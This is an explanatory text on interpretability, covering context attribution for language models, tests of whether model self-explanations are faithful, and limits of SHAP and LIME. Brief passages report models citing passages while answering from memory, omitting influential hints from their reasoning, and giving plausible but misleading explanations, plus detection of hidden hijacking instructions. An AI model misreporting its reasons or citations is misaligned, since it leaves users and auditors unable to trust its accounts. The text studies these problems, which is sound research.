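Explaining what a language model has written is harder than explaining a credit score. A credit model turns a few dozen inputs into one number, whereas a language model may turn a prompt of thousands of tokens into a page of text. That leaves no single score to explain and too many inputs to test one at a time. Each test also requires running a large model again.

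### Turning a passage into a number

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(passage) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | prompt, text so far).

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer, P, is their product, 0.36. An explainer can alter the prompt, append the original answer and compute the new P with a single run through the model (a forward pass). Generating a new answer would take about one forward pass per token.

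P depends on the exact wording. If removing a paragraph leads the model to write "fell by half" instead of "dropped 50%", P falls sharply even though the claim is the same. Explaining a short statement, such as a date, therefore makes more sense than explaining a whole page.

When an interface returns text without probabilities, users can run each version of the prompt many times and count how often the answer changes. With 30 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so small effects are easy to miss.

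### ContextCite and a faster successor

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for finding the parts of a supplied text that led to a statement. Its method closely follows LIME, with sentences as the parts, but does not weight the altered copies by their closeness to the original text. Each copy keeps each sentence with probability one half. The linear model predicts the logit of the original statement's probability p, which is log(p/(1 − p)). The logit can take any value, so it suits a linear fit better than p, which must lie between 0 and 1.

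In one example, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because the statement depended mainly on two of those sentences. Removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 passes. Across three datasets and two small language models, ContextCite with 32 copies matched or beat attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding the sentences that mattered. It can also help with security, since it ranked a hidden instruction meant to hijack the model as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

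The scores concern what caused the model to write a statement, which may differ from what supports it. Suppose a model turns a report's sentence that profits did not rise into a claim that they rose. ContextCite should pick out the original sentence, which a developer needs to trace the error. A reader checking the claim needs a search for supporting evidence, which should find nothing.

A faster method, AT2, comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. A transformer has many attention heads, and each one's weights record how strongly it draws on each earlier token. Averaging the weights over all heads gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others. AT2 instead learns how far to rely on each head:

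score of a source = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from head h to the source).

AT2 learns the coefficients θₕ by removing random parts of 2,000 training examples, which takes about 64,000 forward passes. Explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of one pass, and the results are about as good as those of methods that make many removals for every answer. A method that uses 32 passes per answer would match AT2's total computation, including training, after about 2,000 answers. Unlike ContextCite, which needs only probabilities, AT2 needs access to the model's internals.

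### Two documents that repeat each other

Suppose a model answers a question using two documents. The probability of its answer is 0.1 with neither document and 0.9 with either one or both.

Leave-one-out removes one document at a time and gives each a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the probability stays at 0.9 as long as the other document remains. A reader could conclude that neither document mattered, although removing both would cut the probability to 0.1. Shapley values avoid this by averaging each document's contribution over both orders in which the two can be added. The first document added raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.4.

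The same Shapley values can also describe quite different situations:

| Situation | Neither | One document | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each adds separately | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both are necessary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If a publisher retracts one of the documents, the model still gives the answer in the first row but not in the third, yet the Shapley values are identical in both. ContextCite's regression does not distinguish the rows either. Apart from the lasso's shrinkage, it gives each document a weight of 2.2 on the logit scale in all three. Leave-one-out is therefore also needed to show what removing a document would do.

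As with the fever and the cough, the missing information is the interaction, here the joint effect minus the sum of the separate ones. It is −0.8 in the first row, 0 in the second and +0.8 in the third. A prompt with hundreds of words or sentences has far too many possible interactions to test them all. But Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when a group of parts interacts strongly, smaller subsets of the group usually have noticeable effects too. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns, so ProxySPEX masks random parts of the prompt, fits a sum of trees to the model's outputs and extracts the strongest interactions from the trees. It reproduced the outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that give each part a single score, and used a tenth as many queries as an earlier method, SPEX. But SPEX needed about 20,000 queries for a prompt with 100 parts,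 and a tenth of that, about 2,000, is still a lot for explaining one answer.

Redundancy matters whenever people divide credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure of leave-one-out when two AI agents can substitute for each other. *MaxShapley* (2025) aims to divide credit among the websites behind an AI-generated search answer. It scores the sources and then solves subproblems in which a group of sources is worth as much as its best member. If two sources score 0.9 and 0.6, each gets half of the first 0.6 and the better one also gets the remaining 0.3, for totals of 0.6 and 0.3. The method doesn't need to sample subsets of sources, but its results can only be as accurate as the initial scores.

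### When the model already knew the answer

A model's memory can act like a second document that nobody can remove. If the model would give the answer with probability 0.9 without any documents, a document that states the answer adds nothing, so its leave-one-out score and Shapley value are both zero.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested this by training three open models on texts about cybersecurity and then putting passages from those texts in the prompt. It compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite, before and after the training. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings of the passages. The scores shifted lower for three of the methods.

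Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should still count. That seems too harsh on methods designed to predict the effect of removing a passage, since the effect has become smaller. But a low score could mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already had the information. The researchers also adapted the methods to label each passage as new to the model or already in its memory. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

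Changing a fact reveals more than deleting it, because the model cannot have memorised the false version. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took questions that a model had answered with retrieved passages, changed a value such as a date throughout the passages, and asked again. If a bridge's opening date is changed from 1932 to 1957, an answer of 1957 must come from the passages and an answer of 1932 from memory.

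Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory. The rate depended on how far the dates in the source were moved. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% for shifts of 2 to 5 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures how believable the false date is, and the smallest shifts are probably the best guide to ordinary use. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's output also included an objection to the altered source.

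In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at spotting these claims, even though the cited passages now contradicted them. Leave-one-out did only slightly better, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed token with and without the documents worked best, scoring 0.79.

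Abbas and colleagues consider even this too weak to act on, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose 8% of claims come from the model's memory, and a detector catches 70% of those but also flags 30% of the rest. Only about one flag in six would be correct. For now, readers who need to rely on a citation have to check the source themselves.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model why it gave an answer requires no special access and yields an explanation in plain language. But the explanation is also generated text, and a model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. Researchers have three main ways to check whether a stated reason affected the answer.

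One way to test a model's explanation is to plant a factor and see whether the explanation mentions it. For example, a researcher adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to B and its explanation leaves out the professor, the explanation has omitted a cause. Turpin and colleagues (2023) used planted cues this way in an early study of unfaithful explanations. The design is clean but narrow. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that it becomes less informative as models get better at resisting such cues.

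Another way is to change the factor that the model names. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models propose an edit to the input that would change their answer, then makes the edit and checks whether the answer changes. It also measures how small the edit is, because rewriting an entire review would usually change the verdict without explaining it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks a model which of three parts of a prompt affects its answer most. It removes each part in turn, samples five answers each time, and treats the part whose removal changes the answer most often as the correct choice. In one arithmetic problem about a jigsaw puzzle, the correct answer is 1 hour, but without the part that asks for hours, the model usually answers 60, the number of minutes.

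A removal test can make a good explanation look bad. In the two-document example, an explanation that names the first document is at least half right, but removing that document does not change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations for other reasons too: a model's answers vary from run to run, and asking for an explanation can itself alter the answer. Testers can deal with the variation by repeating runs, and can keep the request from altering the answer by asking for the explanation only after the answer is complete.

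The third way is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then showed other models the answer and a similar case that differed in one or two features. These predictors guessed the first model's answer to the new case, once with its explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

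gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some real information. The average gain was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diabetes.

Some models answer the same question differently on different runs, so perfect prediction was impossible. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness limited the gain for Qwen3-32B to 78%, more than twice the actual gain of 36%.

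They also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The stated principle sounds reasonable, and nobody could have discovered the problem from a single answer.

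These results come mostly from questions with two possible answers, based on tables turned into short descriptions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also finds that explanations help both people and models acting as judges, but how much they help depends on how researchers construct the new questions.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in responses to real user prompts. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The model had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

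The CHIVE system automatically finds and investigates thousands of such cases, for about $1 to $2 each. For each case, an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts. The agent's explanations can be wrong, so the researchers use only the measured outcomes as ground truth.

They then gave another AI agent the original exchange and asked whether an edit to it would change the behaviour. Access to three tools that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. This is disappointing, although the agent was not allowed to change the activations, and doing so might have exposed the link.

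When a user already suspects a specific cause, editing the prompt and rerunning it is usually better than any of these explanations, because it directly measures the effect that an explanation would have to predict. Explanations are more valuable when the user has no suspicion or when no clean edit exists. For example, a user can't easily edit the prompt to remove a model's internal representation that it is being tested.

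### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model reads this reasoning while writing the answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer, whereas an explanation requested afterwards cannot. Written reasoning is therefore more promising as evidence of how the model reached its answer, but the model may not have used it, and it may be incomplete.

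Researchers can remove a sentence from a model's written reasoning and measure how much the answer's probability changes, just as they do with supplied documents. AT2 learned to predict these effects for a small reasoning model and did about as well as methods that perform many removals for each answer. These methods show which sentences the answer depends on, but they can't reveal a cause that the model never wrote down.

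Planting a cue in the prompt can reveal when a model's written reasoning omits something that affected its answer. Turpin and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning, and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) later found that reasoning models could leave out a hint that had determined their answer. A hint can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning because it stays in the prompt while the model writes its answer.

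The prediction test covers both kinds of explanation. In their main experiment, Mayne and colleagues randomized the order of answer and explanation, so some explanations came before the answer. They reached the same conclusions when they used the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. They leave open what would happen if a model had learned to hide its reasons.

### Training a model to explain itself

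Models can learn to predict the results of experiments on themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran large numbers of experiments on a model and then trained a copy of it to describe the results. In one task, the copy had to predict whether removing a hint would change the original model's answer, and to what. In another, it had to predict the effect of replacing some of the original's internal activations with those from a different input. The table gives the share of completely correct descriptions:

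| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half. How well a model answers such questions without training is therefore a poor guide to how well it can learn to answer them.

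Explanations also need to stay accurate when the model changes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's explanations can follow its changing behaviour during training even when some of the training labels are wrong. In a controlled test on hints, this worked when at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour and failed at 60% or less.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the outcomes of their prompt edits. The models got better at predicting their own behaviour in new conversations and in the hint test, which was not part of the training. They did about as well as a stronger outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same exchange. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

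### Does a model know itself better than others do?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can use information about its own workings that an outside observer can't reliably recover from its behaviour. The results of Li and colleagues support this, since Qwen3-8B explained itself much better than Llama-3.1-8B explained it. But on a third task, the older Llama-3-8B described the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B just as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The advantage may therefore come from having similar internals, which a closely related model can share.

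Mayne and colleagues also found an advantage for models' own explanations, which gave gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. They take this as evidence of privileged access, but a model's consistent tendencies could explain it more simply. A model that tends to associate age with heart disease may mention age in its explanation and also rely on it in the next case, without access to how it reached the first answer. Another model that gave the same answer may have different tendencies.

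Training an outsider on the target model's behaviour is a better test because the outsider can learn those tendencies. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data about themselves and about each other, and in both cases the outsider did as well as the model itself. Since Li and colleagues used nearly the same pair of models, the disagreement probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

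The evidence for privileged access is strongest for narrow questions about hints and activations, and weak for the varied behaviour that users see. This weakness is good news for auditors because, if a separate model can learn to explain the target as well as the target does, they can use it even when they suspect that the target has learned to misreport its reasons.

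## What an explanation allows one to infer about the model

A sensible test of feature attributions is also whether they help someone predict a model's next answer, because people mostly want to know what the model would do with a slightly different input. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, and found that 75.4% of them inferred the direction of a feature's effect from the attributions, though that inference is often wrong.

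### A negative attribution for a feature that raises the output

A feature can have a negative attribution even when raising it would raise the output. This happens even with the linear credit score from the first section, where more income raises the score, but an applicant with an income of 40 got an attribution of −40 for income because the average was 50. Someone who knows the average can divide −40 by the difference of −10 to get the true slope of 4.

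With a curved function, the correction can fail too. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline of −0.8 or 0.8 with equal chance:

- The output at x = 1 is 0.
- The outputs at the two baseline values are 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64.
- The attribution is therefore 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.
- The slope at x = 1 is 2 × 1 − 1 = +1.

SHAP and integrated gradients both give x an attribution of −0.64, because the only feature has to receive the whole difference between the model's output at x = 1 and its average output over the baseline. The baseline values average zero, so x is 1 above the average, and dividing the attribution by 1 to estimate the slope leaves the wrong sign. The attribution is correct, but it compares x = 1 with two other points, one of them far away, while the slope depends only on how the model behaves right next to x = 1.

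Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such cases are common among functions of this kind. If the function is ax² − x and a comes from a standard normal distribution, the attribution with this baseline has the wrong sign whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time.

### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes while feature j stays within a distance δ of its current value and the other features stay fixed. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and chooses between them by looking at the attribution. The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

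- Complete: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X comes from the baseline.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then feature j gets the same attribution as it would if fⱼ were the whole model.

Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild conditions. The theorem also assumes that the baseline sometimes takes values of feature j more than δ away from its value at x; a single such training example is enough. It further assumes that the model class is rich enough to combine either behaviour near x with linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

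Under these assumptions, any rule for choosing between the two possibilities satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

When the rule decides whether a model falls or rises, specificity is the chance that it correctly answers "rises" for a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance that it correctly answers "falls" for a falling one. Each is measured on the model of that kind for which the rule does worst. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

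To see how the proof works, suppose a model has one feature, with x = 0 and a baseline of 3, and the user cares about values between −1 and 1. The attribution is f(0) − f(3).

| Behaviour between −1 and 1 | Slope beyond 1 | f(3) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises: f = x | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls: f = −x | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat: f = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat: f = 0 | 2 | 4 | −4 |

An attribution of zero alone does not distinguish the first three models. The last model's output does not change when the feature changes slightly, but the feature still receives a large attribution. The general proof constructs such models for any pair of behaviours. It fixes the model's behaviour near x, then chooses a slope further out that produces the required attribution. For models with several features, it sums one-feature functions. Linearity allows the proof to treat feature j alone, and completeness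 then determines its attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem implies that a value near zero cannot guarantee that a feature has no effect, provided the features have more than a few possible values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover yes/no features like these criteria. But the earlier example, in which x₁ guaranteed the output and had a Shapley value of zero, also used yes/no features, so the inference isn't safe for them either.

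### Do trained networks behave this badly?

A theorem about the worst model in a class may have little to do with the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables and three of them collections of small images, and computed attributions for 20 examples per network. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, spread the feature's values over 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on every copy. They tested two tasks:

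- Recourse: does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it does? The simulated user answers yes if the attribution is above some threshold.
- Spurious features: is the output unusually sensitive to the feature? The simulated user answers yes if the attribution is large, whatever its sign.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, whatever the threshold. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets but not others. On images, every method performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide.

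The recourse result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems. The simulated user never corrects for the feature's distance from the baseline, so SHAP would fail this test even on a linear model, just as it gave −40 for income. This probably also explains why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No value is below the minimum, so the distance can't reverse the sign. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses attributions in this way, and their theorem rules out a guarantee for any corrected version of it. The missing correction is also a weaker excuse for failures on spurious features, where the sign doesn't matter.

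The image experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary use because they treat each pixel as a separate feature, while people look at whole regions of a heatmap. SHAP does better when the question matches what it measures, as in the earlier experiment where loan applicants reset features to the average.

### When an explanation adds information

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation gives the user any information about the model beyond the prediction itself. Their framework starts from a class F of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction for an input x rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more:

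- F_predict contains the models in F that make the same prediction for x as the real model.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the same explanation is also correct.

An explanation is informative if it restricts what the model could predict for other inputs. More exactly, there must be a nonzero probability that, on a random sample of inputs, some model in F_predict produces a pattern of predictions that no model in F_explain could produce.

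An explanation must rule out more than a few models to be informative. The gradient of a decision tree is almost always zero, which rules out only trees with a split exactly at the input x. Moving that split slightly gives a tree with the same predictions on the sample, so the gradient is uninformative. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is also uninformative, though perfectly faithful.

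In the credit score example, what the user can infer depends on what they already know about the model. If they know it is linear, they can calculate every other applicant's score from one score and the two slopes. If the model can deviate from a linear formula by up to one point, in smooth wiggles of any steepness, the slope at one applicant could come entirely from a wiggle, so the user can't infer anything about other applicants from it. Comparing the scores at incomes of 40 and 50 would still give a useful estimate of the formula's income slope, because the wiggles could change that estimate by at most 0.2.

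The main results follow the same pattern:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope; all polynomials | Functions whose slope is limited and changes only gradually; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP values | Trees of unlimited depth, and sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees up to a fixed depth |
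| Anchor | Trees of unlimited depth, if the precision is below 1 | Trees up to a fixed depth; all trees, if the precision is exactly 1 |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a limited slope, if the user also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous functions |

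From the closest counterfactual to x, the user can infer the model's decision across a whole region instead of at a single point, because every input nearer to x must get the original decision. Most programs don't guarantee that they will find the closest counterfactual.

These results depend on what the user knows about the model as well as on the model itself. If a bank uses a very shallow tree but doesn't reveal this, an applicant who gets SHAP values can't rule out a deep one. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, although the proof for anchors requires that the anchors don't overlap.

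### How far these results reach

Both theories concern what one can infer from an explanation with certainty. A doctor might reasonably expect a trained model to be fairly smooth and treat an explanation as good evidence even if it rules nothing out. Günther and colleagues leave that kind of probabilistic reasoning to future work. They also assume that the explainer computes its explanation exactly. This assumption strengthens their negative results, because an estimate can't contain information that the exact value lacks, but their positive results may not hold for explanations computed in practice.

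The theorems cover tabular data, not text or language models, and they assume continuous features. The proof for SHAP relies on this assumption. Apart from the model's average output, the SHAP values for x depend only on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. With continuous features, a random sample almost never contains such an input, so a deep enough tree can fit the whole sample and still have the required SHAP values. But real tables often record age in whole years, so many patients have the same age, and the proof doesn't carry over to such data.

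The positive results can be very modest. A tree with ten levels of splits has up to 1,024 leaves, each with its own prediction. A counterfactual is informative for such trees because it uses up one leaf, so one fewer is available to fit other data. This meets the definition of informativeness, but an applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient.

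Wang and colleagues provide some evidence about typical cases. They simulated 81 datasets, trained a well-tuned model on each, and checked whether a feature's SHAP value rose and fell with the true outcome as the feature changed. It usually did, and tracking these changes is a better way to use SHAP than looking at the sign of one value. LIME's coefficients did worse, and in the worst cases their direction was right only about half the time. These tests compare explanations with the process that generated the data, so some failures may come from errors in the model rather than in the explanation. That comparison matters because 42.5% of the studies in their review used explanations as evidence about the data, not just the model.

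Some important features have no single direction of effect. In simulations with known effects, *$\phi$-Table* (2025) reports that many of the features with the largest SHAP values had no clear direction.

### A rising plot and a falling prediction

Plotting a feature's SHAP values for many people, instead of relying on a single value, can still mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who sees that the SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for patients aged 53. The doctor concludes that the model would predict a higher risk of heart disease if the patient were older. That conclusion is guaranteed only if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions that each use one feature. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values rise with age among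 similar patients, but the patient's predicted risk falls when only age increases.

The reason is that changing one feature can also change the SHAP values of the others. Suppose a risk score is a − 1.5az, where a is age in decades above the average and z is 1 for the 10% of patients with some condition, which is unrelated to age. For a patient with the condition:

| | Change per extra decade |
|---|---|
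| SHAP value of age | +0.175 |
| SHAP value of the condition | −0.675 |
| Risk score | −0.5 |

Anyone who looked only at the plot for age would get the direction wrong.

To check the plot, they vary age directly for the patient and the 50 most similar patients, and draw the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as a band around it. If the band is narrow, the doctor can use the plot to estimate the effect of age for patients like this one. If it is wide, the plot doesn't show how the prediction changes with age. Varying age for each patient produces the individual curves from the section on effect plots, so a doctor who only wants to know about age could look at the patient's own curve and skip the SHAP values.

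### Asking the model instead

Many questions that people try to answer with attributions can be answered directly by running the model. To find out whether an income of 45 would get an applicant approved, a developer can change the income and run the model once. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, getting the right answers took 20 model runs per feature. SHAP used many more runs for each table row, averaging over 100 baseline rows and 500 samples of feature sets, and was usually no better than guessing.

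If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, a few queries can be enough to guarantee that a change of a given size is detected. Suppose the output never changes by more percentage points than the feature does, and the developer wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 5 points ever changes the output by 1 point. If it does, querying the model with the feature raised by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points is certain to reveal some change.

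The number of queries needed rises steeply when many features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect such a change more than 90% of the time. This looks optimistic because their formula doesn't account for the edges of the range. If the output changes only when all ten features are near their upper limits, random queries find the change about a thousand times less often.

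Direct queries can also create off-distribution inputs, and they require the user to know what to ask. Attributions help with the second problem, because a developer with hundreds of features and no particular suspicion can start with the largest attributions and test each one. This may expose a fault, as when LIME picked out words from message headers, and a false lead wastes only a few queries. Günther and colleagues accept explanations as a heuristic for debugging and exploring data, and Wang and colleagues recommend using them to propose hypotheses but not to confirm them. A misleading value near zero is more dangerous than a false lead, because nobody goes on to test that feature.

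### What the user needs to know first

Users need a precise question for anything more than exploration. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics, which summarise something complicated and need a stated interpretation to be usable. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it could improve decisions on a specified task. "Which features matter?" is too vague for either approach, while "Would this applicant be approved with 5,000 more in savings?" is specific enough and may not need an attribution to answer.

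The user also needs to know that the model is simple or stable enough for the intended inference, which differentiability alone doesn't ensure. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all polynomials, even though polynomials are infinitely differentiable, and Létoffé and colleagues cite work arguing that misleading SHAP scores also occur in arbitrarily differentiable models.

Explanation cards let the provider supply this knowledge. In an example based on German credit data, a card advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It also says that the advice remains valid with larger savings, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the decision. An applicant would be unlikely to guess the checking account condition from the counterfactual alone.

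Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative when it comes with a region in which it stays valid. The region may be too small to be useful, but the applicant can see when it is. Their example uses a decision tree, whose regions are easy to read off. Establishing such a region for a large neural network would be much harder. They leave the question of whether the cards reduce misreadings to future user studies.

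## The uncertainty that an explanation adds

Even when a question about one prediction is precise, repeated runs of an explanation method can give different answers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) describes Alice, whom a model confidently classifies as a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main features. A second run, with the same model and the same data, ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest.

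Such differences have four sources:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Random sampling in the explainer | SHAP fills in missing features from a different random set of baseline rows |
| The explainer's settings | The analyst chooses another baseline, or records age in bands instead of years |
| The choice among equally good models | The bank retrains its model and gets a different one that is just as accurate |
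| The choice of method | The analyst uses LIME instead of SHAP |

These uncertainties are separate from the model's uncertainty about its prediction. A repayment probability of 0.6 leaves it uncertain whether the applicant will repay, but if the model is simple enough, the bank can calculate exactly how much income contributed to the 0.6. In Alice's case, by contrast, the prediction is confident but the explanation is unstable, a combination that Hwang and colleagues found to be common.

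### How much more sampling can help

Random sampling and retraining both produce a spread of attributions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, split the total variance into a part for each:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | M]) + E[Var(R | M)],

where R is the attribution of one feature and M is the trained model. The first term is model variability, which measures how far the average attribution differs from model to model. The second is explainer variability, which measures how far repeated runs on the same model differ. The split assumes that the explainer's random draws are independent of the training.

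Suppose training is equally likely to produce either of two models. Over many runs of the explainer, the attribution for income averages 0.3 in one model and 0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each.

- Both averages are 0.1 away from their mean of 0.2, so the model variability is 0.1² = 0.01.
- The explainer variability is 0.05² = 0.0025.

The total variance is 0.0125, and more sampling can remove at most a fifth of it, which would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.112 to 0.1. If the two averages were 0.21 and 0.19 instead, explainer variability would make up 96% of the total variance, and more sampling would remove nearly all of it.

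To estimate the two parts, an analyst has to run the explainer several times on each of several models. Chen and colleagues ran LIME once per model in their own experiments, so they could estimate only the total.

Which part of the uncertainty matters depends on the claim. If the first model refused an applicant, the second model's attributions are irrelevant to the reason, and only the 0.0025 counts. A researcher who claims that income generally predicts default should count both parts, as should a bank that retrains its model every quarter and wants its explanations to stay consistent.

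The formula does not cover the choice of settings or methods, because nobody picks a setting such as the baseline at random. An explanation that compares an applicant with all applicants answers a different question from one that compares them with applicants in the same trade, and an average of the two would not answer either question.

### Equally good models

Model multiplicity is also called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. Fisher and colleagues used this idea in their study of COMPAS.

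In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied three sources of randomness in neural network training one at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks for each setting, then compared the attributions of pairs of near-optimal networks that predicted the same class for the same input.

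Changing the starting weights often left fewer networks in the Rashomon set, but their predictions differed more. On tabular data, these networks also generally had the least overlap in their most important features. The number of good models therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much their explanations differ, and an analyst who only reshuffles the training data may underestimate that difference.

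Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of retraining the model and rerunning SHAP. Retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations on their small datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows, while rerunning SHAP caused more on the datasets with about 45,000 rows. This fits earlier work, cited by Apicella and colleagues, in which explanations became more consistent across models as the training data grew.

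### Repeated runs

For each SHAP run, Hwang and colleagues drew 100 baseline rows, a number common in SHAP's tutorials. They found that the usual distance between two sets of attributions can hide changes in the ranking. For example, if three features get 0.101, 0.100 and 0.099 in one run and 0.099, 0.100 and 0.101 in the next, the distance is only 0.003, but a different feature comes first. The change in ranking is trivial here because the three features are practically tied, and the explanation should present them that way.

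More stable results are not necessarily more accurate. Using cluster centres instead of random rows as the baseline made SHAP's results vary less between runs, but they could differ sharply from the results with the full training data as the baseline. This is because changing the baseline changes the comparison that SHAP makes.

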